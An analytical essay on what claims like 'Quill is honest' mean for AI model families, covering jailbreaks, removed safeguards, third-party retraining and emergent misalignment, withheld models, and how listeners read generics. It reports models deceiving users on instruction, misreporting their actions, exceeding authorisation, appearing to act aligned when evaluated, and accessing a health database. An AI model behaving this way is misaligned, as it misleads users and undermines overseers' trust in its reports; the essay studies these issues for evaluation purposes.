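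Past versions can provide some evidence for the premise, but less than one might expect from the number of conversations. Suppose the evaluator has tested four versions in 10,000 conversations each, and they were honest in 97%, 91%, 96% and 88% of them, an average of 93%. For predicting how honest the fifth version will be, she has a sample of four, not 40,000. If the versions' honesty rates are normally distributed around a common average, a 95% prediction interval for the fifth is 93% plus or minus about 15 points, or from about 78% up to the maximum. This also assumes that the developer will keep training its models in much the same way.

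Knowing how the developer works may help more. If the developer trains every version towards the same description of honesty, tests each one under pressure before release, and has withheld versions that failed, the evaluator has reason to expect the next version to be honest too, and so has grounds for writing "Quill is honest" about the family. If she has only the sample, she should write "Quill 4 was honest in 96% of ordinary conversations", and name the language if she tested in only one.

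## Whether jailbroken and retrained versions count as exceptions

An evaluator who samples Quill 4's conversations normally tests the model as its developer released it, but many people will meet it in some other condition. If it lies to them, somebody who has called Quill honest has to decide whether those lies count against her claim. There are five cases to consider:

1. An instructed role. A business tells Quill to play somebody, such as Max, the broadband salesman who denies that there is a cancellation fee.
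2. A jailbreak. A user jailbreaks one conversation, and the next one starts without the jailbreak.
3. Missing safeguards. Somebody runs the same weights without the filters that normally surround them.
4. Retraining by someone else. A third party trains the weights further and offers the result, a derivative, to the public.
5. A withheld model. The developer builds a version, tests it and decides not to release it.

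### Masked, lost or never there

Honesty is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Philosophers usually discuss simpler dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts from an obvious analysis:

x is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if x would do M if C occurred.

Mark Johnston's example of a glass in protective packing is a problem for this view. The glass wouldn't break if somebody struck it, yet it still seems fragile. Johnston says the packing masks its fragility. Alexander Bird calls this kind of interference an antidote, because a poison is still poisonous when somebody takes it with its antidote.

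Other interference removes the disposition itself, unlike the packing around the glass, which leaves the disposition in place. C. B. Martin imagines a live wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it dead at that moment. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live whenever a conductor approaches.

A thing can also seem to have a disposition it never had. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates the sound tears the dish apart when he hears it. The dish breaks when struck, but only because of him.

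When Quill lies, its honesty may be masked or lost, or Quill may never have been honest. Lewis's argument suggests a way to find out. He assumes that a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself, so an exact duplicate in different surroundings must have the same ones. An engineer can load a second copy of Quill's weights and ask the same question without the jailbreak. If the copy tells the truth, the jailbreak was probably masking its honesty. Retraining can't be left out in the same way, because it changes the weights.

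Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that dispositions can be masked. They say that a packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. They would presumably say that a jailbroken Quill isn't disposed to tell the truth, only to tell it when it hasn't been jailbroken. This is mostly a disagreement about which conditions to include in the disposition. It matters more when the interference is permanent and internal. Packing isn't part of a glass, but an instance that has played Max since it started has Max's instructions as part of its make-up. Some philosophers hold that a thing with this kind of interference lacks the disposition, in which case the instance would not be honest even if the weights it shares with thousands of truthful instances are honest.

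### Whether honesty has to withstand pressure

One could object that a trait that gives way under pressure was never honesty, because being honest includes resisting pressure. A man who stops telling the truth when it is to his disadvantage was never honest, so he has no honesty to be masked. On this view, Quill's defenders are only making another excuse when they say its honesty was masked.

The objection is right about pressure. A fragile object shows its fragility when it is struck, and packing can keep it from breaking. Honesty, at least in its more demanding form, shows when there is a reason to lie. Pressing Quill to mislead is therefore more like striking the object than packing it, so the 360 lies Quill told under pressure in 10,000 conversations are failures of honesty.

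But one failure doesn't show that the trait is absent, just as a fragile glass can survive a few knocks and still be fragile. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman also stress that one thing can be more disposed to break than another, so a disposition needn't be all or nothing. Quill tells the truth in 60% of pressured conversations, and its rivals do so in 45%. It therefore has some of the demanding sort of honesty, and more than its rivals have, though a law firm might reasonably want much more.

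Whether the objection extends to jailbreaks depends on how they work. If a witness lies for a bribe, we conclude that she wasn't very honest, but we don't conclude this if somebody slips her a drug that makes her say whatever he suggests. A jailbreak that gives the model a reason to lie is like the bribe, and we should count it as pressure. One that disrupts the model without giving it any such reason is more like the drug, and is a much better candidate for a mask.

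A witness can also be fooled. Suppose somebody uses a forged message to convince Quill that a company's customers have all agreed to take part in an exercise about fraud. Quill's false statements to them would show poor judgement, but not an intention to mislead people who hadn't agreed. Real models differ in how easily they can be fooled like this. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

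Not every jailbroken model is dishonest. A model that gives a user correct instructions for something forbidden has broken a restriction but told the truth. The 10% figure for jailbroken Quill is an assumption, and tests for misuse may not show how honest a jailbroken model is. Anthropic lists this area as a blind spot of its automated audit, which mostly uses jailbreaks to look for misuse and doesn't investigate subtler changes in behaviour after a jailbreak.

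Instructed roles need the same care. If Quill plays a villain in a story, and the user knows it is a story, nothing Quill says is meant to mislead her, so the role neither masks its honesty nor removes it. Playing Max is different because real customers rely on what Quill, as Max, tells them about the fee. An employee who told them the same thing on her manager's orders would have given in to pressure, and it seems that Quill has too.

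Anthropic found this behaviour in Mythos 5.1. It describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because Mythos 5.1 more often follows system prompts (a business's standing instructions to a model) that ask it to say things it knows are false, when it judges the falsehoods fairly harmless. But in the automated audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models. For example, it was less likely to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

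These findings are compatible because the audit scores unprompted deception separately from compliance with instructions to deceive, and a model can do better on one while doing worse on the other. An earlier Claude model acted as judge. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, so a customer couldn't use them to work out how often Mythos 5.1 lies.

### One model under two names

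Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic released them together in September 2026, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted individuals and organisations. Fable's additional safeguards block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where useful knowledge can also do great harm. *Behold Mythos!* describes how such safeguards worked on the earlier Fable 5. Classifiers, programs that sort requests, flagged those on certain subjects. The system then either refused them or handed them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user it had done so.

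Whether Mythos is an exception to a claim about Fable depends on the trait. Suppose people say that Fable refuses dangerous requests in biology. A classifier may be responsible for many of those refusals, so one can't conclude that the underlying model would refuse without it. Similarly, when Opus 4.8 answers a request that someone sent to Fable 5, an honest answer is evidence about Opus.

Honesty is different, because these safeguards aren't there to prevent lies. If Mythos gives a vetted biologist an answer that Fable would have blocked, that answer may still be perfectly honest. Anthropic's audit tested Mythos 5.1, but its results also support claims about Fable 5.1, provided that the classifiers don't much affect how truthful the remaining answers are. That assumption is far safer than the one needed to apply results from Quill 4 to Quill 5, whose weights differ. Fable 5.1 and Mythos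 5.1 have the same weights, so they should count as one version in a tally of honest versions of Claude.

Quill's filter, by contrast, was supposed to block lies, and without it the product's honesty rate would fall from 91.9% to 70%. Removing the filter leaves the weights as honest as they were and exposes lies they already tended to produce. A company that buys the weights alone should therefore go by the 70% figure. The developer can still call the complete product honest, much as a carmaker can call a car quiet because of its soundproofing.

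### A derivative that outnumbers the original

Suppose a third party downloads Quill's weights, trains them further to sell bad investments, and ends up with a derivative that is honest in 5% of its conversations. It is free, and it soon has ten conversations for every one that the original has. The combined rate is

(1 × 91.9 + 10 × 5) / 11 = 141.9 / 11 = 12.9%

The developer hasn't changed anything, and its own customers get the same answers as before. But anyone who reads "Quill is honest" as a claim about how often Quill is honest must now either reject the claim or leave the derivative out of the count.

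The claim would become false on Cohen's relative reading once the derivative had about 4% as many conversations as the original, because Quill would then fall below its rivals' 88.8%. Quill would fall below half, and so fail his absolute test, once the derivative had about 93% as many. If listeners readily divide Quill into the original and the derivative, his homogeneity condition fails however few people use the derivative, because the derivative's 5% is far below what the condition requires of each part.

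Leaving the derivative out seems reasonable, but the honesty rate can't justify doing so, because someone has to decide what counts as a member of the family before calculating the rate. The developer can't exclude the derivative for being dishonest, since any family would look honest if one removed its dishonest members first. A fair rule must also apply to derivatives that would raise the rate. Suppose a group of hospitals retrained Quill for its own patients, and this derivative was honest in 99% of its conversations and just as popular. Including it would raise the combined rate to 98.4%. A developer that wanted to include the hospitals' model and exclude the fraudster's would need a reason other than their scores.

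Having weights that descend from Quill's isn't enough to make either derivative a good example of Quill, even though much of what both do may depend on training that Quill's developer paid for. Dogs descend from wolves, but a friendly dog isn't evidence that wolves are friendly.

One could also say that the derivative's lies aren't Quill's because the third party's training caused them. This treats the hospitals' model fairly too, since its extra honesty wouldn't be Quill's either if the hospitals' training explains it. The drawback for a frequency theorist is that she would be deciding which conversations to count by asking why the model behaved as it did, as the views about normal members and characteristic properties require.

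The simplest reason to exclude both derivatives from the Quill family is that Quill's developer released neither. The fraudster's model would join the family if the developer began to sell it as "Quill Invest". By selling it under that name, the developer would be vouching for it, so release is more than a commercial technicality. It therefore seems the best criterion for most claims that buyers and sellers make about Quill.

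The excluded figure can still matter if the third party calls its model Quill and users can't tell the difference. A randomly chosen conversation with something called Quill then has a 12.9% chance of being honest. "Quill is honest" may be true of the developer's family and still badly mislead someone who finds a free copy.

### What narrow retraining changes

A third party can make a model dishonest without intending to. Betley and colleagues' model turned hostile to humans after training on insecure code, an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment. This goes beyond weakened refusals, which can result from even a small amount of further training on harmless material, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

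*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the effects of retraining Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial data. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from none to 40.7%. The model's honesty under pressure, measured on the MASK benchmark, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, a substantial drop but much smaller than the change in its other behaviour. A retrained version that was honest in only 5% of its conversations would probably need training aimed at deception.

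The researchers then tried to restore the model's honesty. They had found a pattern in the original model's internal activity that went with honest answers, and they pushed the retrained model's activity towards that pattern as it wrote. Its honesty rose to 79.4% with one version of the method and 74.6% with another. Both results are far above the original model's 56.3%, so the push seems to have added honesty beyond what the model had before retraining. Without the push, the retrained model starts every new conversation with its altered weights. It is therefore more natural to say that the model has lost some of its honesty than that retraining only masked it, though it still has the internal machinery that honesty uses.

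Retraining Llama produces a second set of weights and leaves the original unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the original can go on using it. If the retrained version lies, that shows what somebody did with a copy. Packing and Martin's device are imperfect models for software because each acts on a single object.

Jailbroken and retrained versions might still reveal something about the original model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misconduct seen after retraining depends on a small set of directions in a model's internal activity, and that these directions exist before retraining. Retraining on four unrelated subjects used the same directions. Removing them from the model's activity throughout retraining reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been retrained made it give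 misaligned answers, up to 45.4% of the time at high doses. Removing them from the weight updates made almost no difference.

Adding the directions by hand shows that the model could behave badly after a particular intervention, but not that it tends to do so without one or that it was bad all along. Martin's dead wire suggests why. The wire is attached to a device that makes it live when touched. It has the copper it needs to conduct electricity, but it is dead until the device acts. A language model similarly has to represent dishonest people in order to write about them. In the experiment with Llama, the original model gave no misaligned answers on the test that its derivative often failed.

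The original model does seem to influence how the derivative turns out. Narrow retraining does uneven damage, with some questions drawing far worse answers than others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model's internal activity as it read a question could be used to predict how well aligned the retrained model's answer would be. Two families could therefore be equally honest on release and differ in how badly the same retraining affects them. A company that plans to retrain Quill has good reason to ask whether its honesty would last, but that is a different question from whether Quill is honest now.

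The evidence also has weaknesses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, describes the cause of the broad effect as still contested. It cites work showing that measured misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The usual scores also don't separate misconduct from a general loss of ability, so a retrained model that gives a false answer may just have become worse at the subject. MASK avoids some of this confusion because it doesn't count honest mistakes as lies.

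### Models that never reach the public

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done in some of them, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". However, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks.

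Nobody outside OpenAI had jailbroken or retrained GPT-6.1 Astra. As far as OpenAI could tell from its tests, the model never had the honesty the company required. Jain compared it with its predecessor and with a standard for release, so the finding doesn't mean that it lied most of the time. But if someone had said that September that OpenAI's models were honest, would this model have counted against the claim?

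If Quill's developer withholds dishonest versions, the statement that Quill is honest can still be true of the models people can use. A supermarket can truthfully say that its apples are unblemished even if it throws out half of what the orchard sends, because customers want to know about the apples on the shelf. Withholding dishonest versions likewise makes the released family more honest. But the orchard's owner can't call the whole crop unblemished based on the apples on the shelf, and a developer can't use its released models alone to show that its training reliably makes models honest. The withheld models are some of the most important evidence for that claim.

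The name of a release can hide the difference. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* recounts that OpenAI released a cheaper model called GPT-6.1 Sol, and then GPT-6.2 versions of both Astra and Sol. A customer looking back over the family would find a GPT-6.1 that passed OpenAI's tests and might never learn of the one that failed.

Choosing models by their test scores can also make the released ones look better than they are. Suppose Quill's developer trains ten candidates, each of which is honest in exactly 92% of ordinary conversations, and tests each in 100 of them. By chance alone, the scores will typically be off by about 2.7 points, and the best of the ten will score about 96% on average. If the developer releases that candidate and accurately reports its score, the score will overstate the model's honesty by about four points. The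 developer could avoid this by testing the chosen model again in new conversations. Testing each candidate in 10,000 conversations would reduce the overstatement to less than half a point.

More testing doesn't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" when releasing it in early September. But according to Transformer, OpenAI had also found the model remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the concern that it might only be pretending to behave well. If candidate models differ in how well they recognise tests, a developer that releases the one with the best score may be selecting for that ability as well as for honesty.

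A withheld model can also become the basis for later releases. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later members of the GPT-6 series. If a later release descends from it, the earlier failures are part of that release's history, and an evaluator would want to know which of them the new training had fixed. Withheld models can also affect outsiders during testing. Rai mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system's database, although OpenAI's customers could not use the model.

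OpenAI at least announced that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so people can take that into account. If Quill's developer quietly abandoned six dishonest versions for every one it released, outsiders couldn't correct for it. A claim about the released family could still be true, but anyone who used it as evidence about the next version would be relying on the developer to keep rejecting dishonest versions.

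### How the five views decide

The reasons for counting or excluding a lie depend on what "Quill is honest" is taken to mean. In the table below, the instructed role is Max, the jailbreak disrupts the model without giving it a reason to lie, and the developer itself offers the version with missing safeguards to some customers. "Counts" means that the lies are evidence against the claim, though they may not be enough to make it false.

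| Case | How often Quill is honest | What normal members are like | What is characteristic of Quill | One character or the kind itself | What the speaker means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed role | Counts, like any other conversation | Disputed: the role is unusual, but obeying it may be what training normally produces | Disputed: the lies are vivid, but the company's instructions partly explain them | Disputed: Max may be a separate character, or Quill's own character may be lying on request | Counts if the listener may have to deal with such roles |
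| Jailbreak | Counts, but has little effect on the rate unless listeners treat jailbroken use as a salient division | Doesn't count, because the jailbreak interferes with normal operation | Disputed: the lies are vivid, but "because it's Quill" explains them poorly | Disputed: another character may have taken over, or the same one may have lapsed | Counts for a security tester, but not for someone who wants recipes |
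| Missing safeguards | Counts in proportion to use | Disputed: the design includes the filter, but training produced the lies without interference | Counts, because the filter was responsible for part of the honesty | Counts, if the character is the same with and without the filter | Counts if the speaker means the weights, but not if she means the complete product |
| Retraining by someone else | Disputed: including the derivative gives 12.9%, and the rate supplies no ground for excluding it | Doesn't count, because the developer's process didn't produce the lies | Doesn't count, because the retraining explains the lies | Disputed: the new character may be a different one, or a corrupted form of the old one | Counts if the listener may meet the derivative under Quill's name |
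| Withheld model | Doesn't count, because it has no conversations with customers | Disputed: the developer rejected it as defective, but its normal training produced it | Disputed: it isn't a member of the family, but it weakens the claim that the developer's training explains the honesty | Doesn't count, unless a released version continues the same character | Counts for a researcher studying the training, but not for a buyer choosing a product |

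## What listeners infer from a trait claim

A customer who hears that Quill is honest usually can't find out which lies the speaker has chosen not to count. She has to form her expectations from that statement alone, and experiments suggest that people who hear a generic expect the trait to be more common than it would need to be for them to accept the generic as true. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, argue that this gap is central to what generics mean.

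### Accepting a generic and learning from one

The experimenters invented animals such as "lorches", which nobody could have prior beliefs about. In one task, they told participants that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches have purple feathers, and asked whether "lorches have purple feathers" is true. In the other task, participants read the generic and estimated what percentage of lorches have purple feathers.

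According to a review by Neufeld and colleagues, the share of lorches with purple feathers at which people accepted "lorches have purple feathers" averaged about 69%, but people who read that sentence estimated the share at about 96%. Some participants accepted it when only 10% of lorches had the feathers. For "most lorches have purple feathers", the two averages were almost the same, at about 77% and 78%.

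Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) give the example of "parrots carry psittacosis", which someone who had never heard of the disease would reasonably take to mean that most parrots have it. They also found that children, like adults, accept such statements when few members of a group have the trait, but assume that most members have it when they hear a new one. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, found the same gap for statements about groups of people. None of these experiments was about AI models, so it is an inference that people treat "Quill is honest" the same way.

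If a customer hears the claim and infers a rate of 96%, the size of her error depends on how she uses Quill.

| Type of conversation | Lies she expects in 100 | Lies Quill tells in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 |
| Pressured to mislead | 4 | 40 |
| Jailbroken | 4 | 90 |
| Usual mix | 4 | About 8 |

If she only wants recipes, her estimate is exactly right. But a law firm whose clients press Quill to slightly distort the truth would get ten times as many lies as it expected.

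Neufeld and colleagues explain how such a gap could spread false beliefs. An expert accepts a generic on modest evidence and repeats it to people who take it to describe nearly every member of the kind. For example, an evaluator might accept "Quill is honest" when the rate of honesty is 70%, and her readers might then infer a rate of 96%. If everyone who hears the claim infers 96%, repeating it won't raise that figure, but it will spread the belief to people who haven't seen her results. The gap could be wider for "Quill deceives people", because people accept generics about dangerous properties even when those properties are less common. However, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, think earlier work may have overestimated this effect.

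The estimate of 96% may also be partly due to the choice of feather colour as the trait. Birds of one species tend to have similar colouring, so if any lorches have purple feathers, probably nearly all of them do. Tessler and Goodman's model of how listeners update their beliefs gives a similar result. Suppose a listener thinks that in 90% of bird species about 1% of the birds have purple feathers, and that in the other 10% of species 95% of them do. After she hears the generic, the probability that lorches belong to the first group is 0.009/0.104 = 0.09, and the probability that they belong to the second is 0.095/0.104 = 0.91. The share of lorches she expects to have purple feathers rises from about 10% to about 87%.

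Honesty is different, because people may expect most assistants to be fairly honest and few to be perfect. In the earlier example, a listener who thought rates of 50%, 70% and 90% equally likely raised her estimate only from 70% to 74%, which would be too low for Quill. The lorch experiments give good reason to think that listeners' beliefs can differ widely from the speaker's evidence, but not that listeners will always overestimate an assistant's honesty.

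### Whether "usually" would be safer

Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal (2023) doubt that a careful speaker could avoid this gap by saying "Quill is usually honest", which would work if only generics had the gap. Two of the three also wrote the review that describes their work, but their criticism of the original method is easy to check.

A participant who accepts "most lorches have purple feathers" whenever more than half of them do will accept it at two of the experiment's five levels, 70% and 90%. These average 80%, although 51% would have been enough for her. Averaging the levels that people accept therefore overstates the lowest level they would accept, and can hide a gap between that level and the one they infer from the statement. The problem is clearer for "at least one lorch has purple feathers". She accepts this at all five levels, which average 50%, although a single lorch in a thousand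 would make it true.

Reuter and colleagues instead used a continuous scale. They asked people for the lowest percentage at which they would accept each sentence, and then what percentage they would infer from it. With this method, the gap between the two percentages appeared for generics and also for "most", "some", "typically" and "usually". Similarly, a cook who asks for "some lemons" would probably agree that one lemon counts as some, but he expects several.

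On these results, the law firm could be almost as badly misled by "Quill is usually honest" as by the plain generic. But the gap does harm only if speakers choose a sentence because it is barely true. Someone who knows that 52% of lorches have blue feathers is more likely to say "about half" than "most". In a second set of experiments by the same researchers (2024), speakers who wanted to inform their listeners chose sentences that would lead to roughly the right estimate. Speakers who stood to gain from a wrong estimate chose sentences that produced one.

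What listeners can infer from a trait claim depends more on who is speaking than on whether the sentence is a generic. A colleague who has used Quill for a year has little reason to say "it's honest" if she has caught it lying every week. An advertiser with the same experience might still say it, because the claim is defensible and buyers will read it as a stronger one.

### The belief in a hidden nature

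Listeners may also form beliefs about why Quill is honest. In psychology, essentialism is the belief that members of a kind share a hidden, lasting nature that causes their common properties. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2011) argues that generics about social groups encourage this belief where it is false. "Women are submissive" suggests that women submit because of their nature, when the cause may be how other people treat them. Someone who objects only that many women aren't submissive doesn't challenge this suggestion.

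Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012) tested the effect with a picture book about an invented group of people called Zarpies. Some children and adults read generics such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees". Others saw the same pictures with "this Zarpie" or "this one" as the subject of the sentence. The experimenters then asked questions such as whether a child born to a Zarpie but adopted by a non-Zarpie would take after its birth mother or its adoptive mother. Readers of the generics were more likely to choose the birth mother. In a further study, parents whom the experimenters had led to think of Zarpies in this way used more than twice as many generics about them when talking to their children.

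Even a favourable generic may lead listeners to infer more about a group than it states. In *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie propose that children take generics as a sign that a category is natural and objective and has distinctive features. On their account, "girls are great at math" can change what a child believes about girls in ways unrelated to mathematics. If adults respond to product names in the same way, "Quill is honest" might persuade a listener that Quill has a nature, and make them quicker to generalise about its competence or its faults.

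The adoption question has a close parallel for AI models when another company retrains Quill's weights. A customer who thinks honesty is part of Quill's nature would expect the retrained model to stay honest, just as one might expect an adopted Zarpie child to keep sleeping in trees. She would also expect honesty from the weights alone, without the filter that raises the product's rate from 70% to 91.9%. Haslanger's objection applies with little change, because the generic encourages the customer to credit the model with honesty that comes partly from its surroundings.

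Unlike women's supposed submissiveness, much of Quill's honesty probably does have an internal cause, its weights. But the customer would be wrong to think this cause is permanent, because a developer can change the weights in the next version.

### How strong the evidence for essentialism is

The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2017) points out that many of these studies compare a generic with a sentence about one individual, so they don't show whether "many Zarpies sleep in tall trees" would have the same effect. She also thinks a listener can draw such conclusions without hearing a generalisation. If a speaker mentions the ethnicity of a friend's abusive husband, the listener will probably assume it is relevant, since there was otherwise no reason to bring it up.

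Hoicka and others (2021) compared generic statements with statements about "most" members of a group. Hearing that Zarpies sleep in tall trees led both children and adults to expect the next Zarpie to sleep in one too, and hearing that most Zarpies do led them to expect this about as readily. But neither sentence made them more likely to essentialise the trait by thinking that a Zarpie child would still sleep in tall trees after growing up somewhere else.

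Noyes and Keil (2019) tried to separate two beliefs that earlier work had treated as one. People who believe a category is a kind, in their sense, think that its members have a good deal in common and that one can learn about the others from one of them. People who believe it has an essence also think that something internal and natural makes its members what they are, that people didn't invent the category, and that a member can never stop being one. Generics had a large effect on belief in a kind and a small effect on belief in an essence. They reliably suggested an essence only when they ascribed a biological property, as "men grow beards" does.

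A company invented the category "Quill" and decides what to sell under the name, so few adults would think that people discovered it or that it has a boundary in nature. They should therefore give low ratings on several of Noyes and Keil's questions about essence, whatever they hear about Quill's honesty. Belief in a kind is more likely to mislead them than belief in an essence. If "Quill is honest" makes a customer think that a fact about one Quill model is probably true of the others, she may rely on Quill 5 because of tests on Quill 4, even if she doesn't believe in a hidden nature.

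Neufeld and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on how researchers measure an essence. Some theorists would say that Noyes and Keil's questions about kinds come closer to essentialism than their questions about essences do. Evidence also conflicts on whether essentialist beliefs lead people to use generics. Bailey and Knobe (2023) found that describing an invented group in terms of a biological essence didn't make readers more willing to endorse generics about it. This fits poorly with the result about parents, though endorsing a generic isn't the same as producing one.

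Context can also change how listeners explain a trait. Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo (2018) told children and adults about a group of children who play an invented ball game. When the story included cues that the group's circumstances explained the habit, adults and five- and six-year-olds readily gave that explanation. Without such cues, most participants attributed the habit to something about the group's members themselves, though older participants did so less. In a later study with children aged three to eight, suitable cues considerably reduced essentialist expectations.

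A seller who calls Quill honest could add a reason. "Quill is honest because a filter checks its answers" is still a generic, but it gives a company no reason to expect the same honesty from the weights alone. "Quill is honest because we train every version to be" places the cause inside the models, and a buyer can infer that this training would have to continue for the claim to hold for the next version.

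### How scientists, the public and chatbots read generics

People who publish tests of AI models often write for colleagues, but customers and chatbots also read their conclusions. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared these audiences using findings from psychology and medicine. They recruited 192 laypeople (with at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They also collected 50 sets of answers from each of two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

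Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions. Six were generics, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six had a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests that". Across participants, every conclusion appeared in all three forms. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to follow it up.

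Past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged ones 0.30 lower. The past tense raised a conclusion's credibility by 0.05 points, while hedging lowered it by 0.14. The past-tense result offers some reassurance to evaluators who worry that readers won't trust a finding about one version in one test, although 0.05 is a tiny difference on a five-point scale.

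The audiences differed more than the average effects suggest. Psychologists rated the generic conclusions as 0.32 points less widely applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower than laypeople did. Experts in other fields didn't differ reliably from laypeople, so knowledge of the field seems to matter more than a higher degree. Likewise, an AI researcher who reads the paper title "Quill models are honest" might think of the small number of versions tested, while an equally educated lawyer might not. The study didn't measure how familiar participants were with each finding, so some of the difference may come from what the experts already knew.

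For past-tense conclusions, the difference between psychologists and laypeople grew to 0.81 points. Psychologists took the past tense as a sign that the finding might not extend beyond the people studied, and laypeople gave it much less weight. Peters and colleagues therefore doubt that the past tense alone will stop the public from overgeneralising. They cite Clelland and Haigh (2025), whose lay readers took generics more broadly than claims with a quantifier, but not more broadly than past-tense claims. So changing "Quill is honest" to "Quill was honest" may do little to keep a customer from overgeneralising. Giving a figure is more likely to help.

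Both chatbots rated generic conclusions as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. The difference in credibility ratings was larger, at 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek. These ratings show how the chatbots respond to certain wordings, whether or not they have beliefs about statins. Some high ratings may be fair, since DeepSeek often referred to other research that supported a finding.

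The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and only 6% preferred the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek, like the people, preferred "this study suggests".

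### When a chatbot passes the finding on

A buyer may read a chatbot's summary instead of the evaluator's report. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it was a generic, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. They then checked how often a summary contained such a conclusion when the original didn't.

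Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Claude models did best, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals in this respect. The most common change was from a claim with a quantity to a generic, as would happen if "Quill 4 was honest in 96% of ordinary conversations" became "Quill is honest". For full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by experts for doctors.

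Asking for accuracy often made things worse. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, its figure rose from 65 to 80, and DeepSeek's rose from 46 to 87. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. So a buyer who adds "be accurate" to her request can't assume that the output will keep the limits of the original finding.

Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence supported its conclusion, so a generalised conclusion could still be correct. They tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, so the percentages may not describe today's assistants. ChatGPT-5 more often chose plain generics in the later study, which suggests that the tendency continued beyond those models, but choosing a wording for an imaginary finding is a different task from summarising an article.

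The evaluator can partly protect her finding from being misread by stating its limits in the same sentence. If she writes "Quill is honest" in the title and mentions on page nine that she tested only one version, even an accurate summary of the title will mislead.

### Whether to avoid generics

Some researchers who connect generics with essentialism have recommended using fewer of them. Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, argue that generics help pass essentialist beliefs about social groups from one generation to the next. They note that people in different cultures and periods have essentialised different groups, so children must learn which groups to essentialise. Neufeld and colleagues cite this paper and Leslie's later work, among other papers, for the advice to limit generics about social groups, especially when talking to children.

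The advice is a response to the harm that stereotypes do to the people they describe. A false generic about Quill mainly harms those who rely on it, or a competitor who loses their business, so the case for caution is weaker. But AI model families are new, and the public hasn't yet settled on a way of thinking about them. If talk about Zarpies can shape what people believe about Zarpies, early talk about Quill may have more influence than the same talk about dogs, because people already know about dogs.

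Saul thinks a general ban on generics would be a mistake, because generics are well suited to criticising society. A critic may want to say "assistants tell customers what suits the company that pays for them" before anyone has measured how often it happens. If critics had to give a rate first, they would often have to keep quiet, because the companies hold the conversation records. Critics can also state the social cause, as the example does by mentioning who pays.

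The experiments now suggest that "most" and "usually" raise many of the same expectations as generics, so a ban on generics would probably achieve little if speakers just switched to those words. The advice to avoid generics makes more sense for people who have more exact information and leave it out. An evaluator who knows that Quill 4 scored 96% in one setting and 60% in another has no good reason to tell her readers only that "Quill is honest". A user who has had a few good experiences with Quill has no figures to give, and her friends will probably know how much to rely on her remark.

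### A version, a setting, a rate and a date

The evaluator could rewrite the claim like this:

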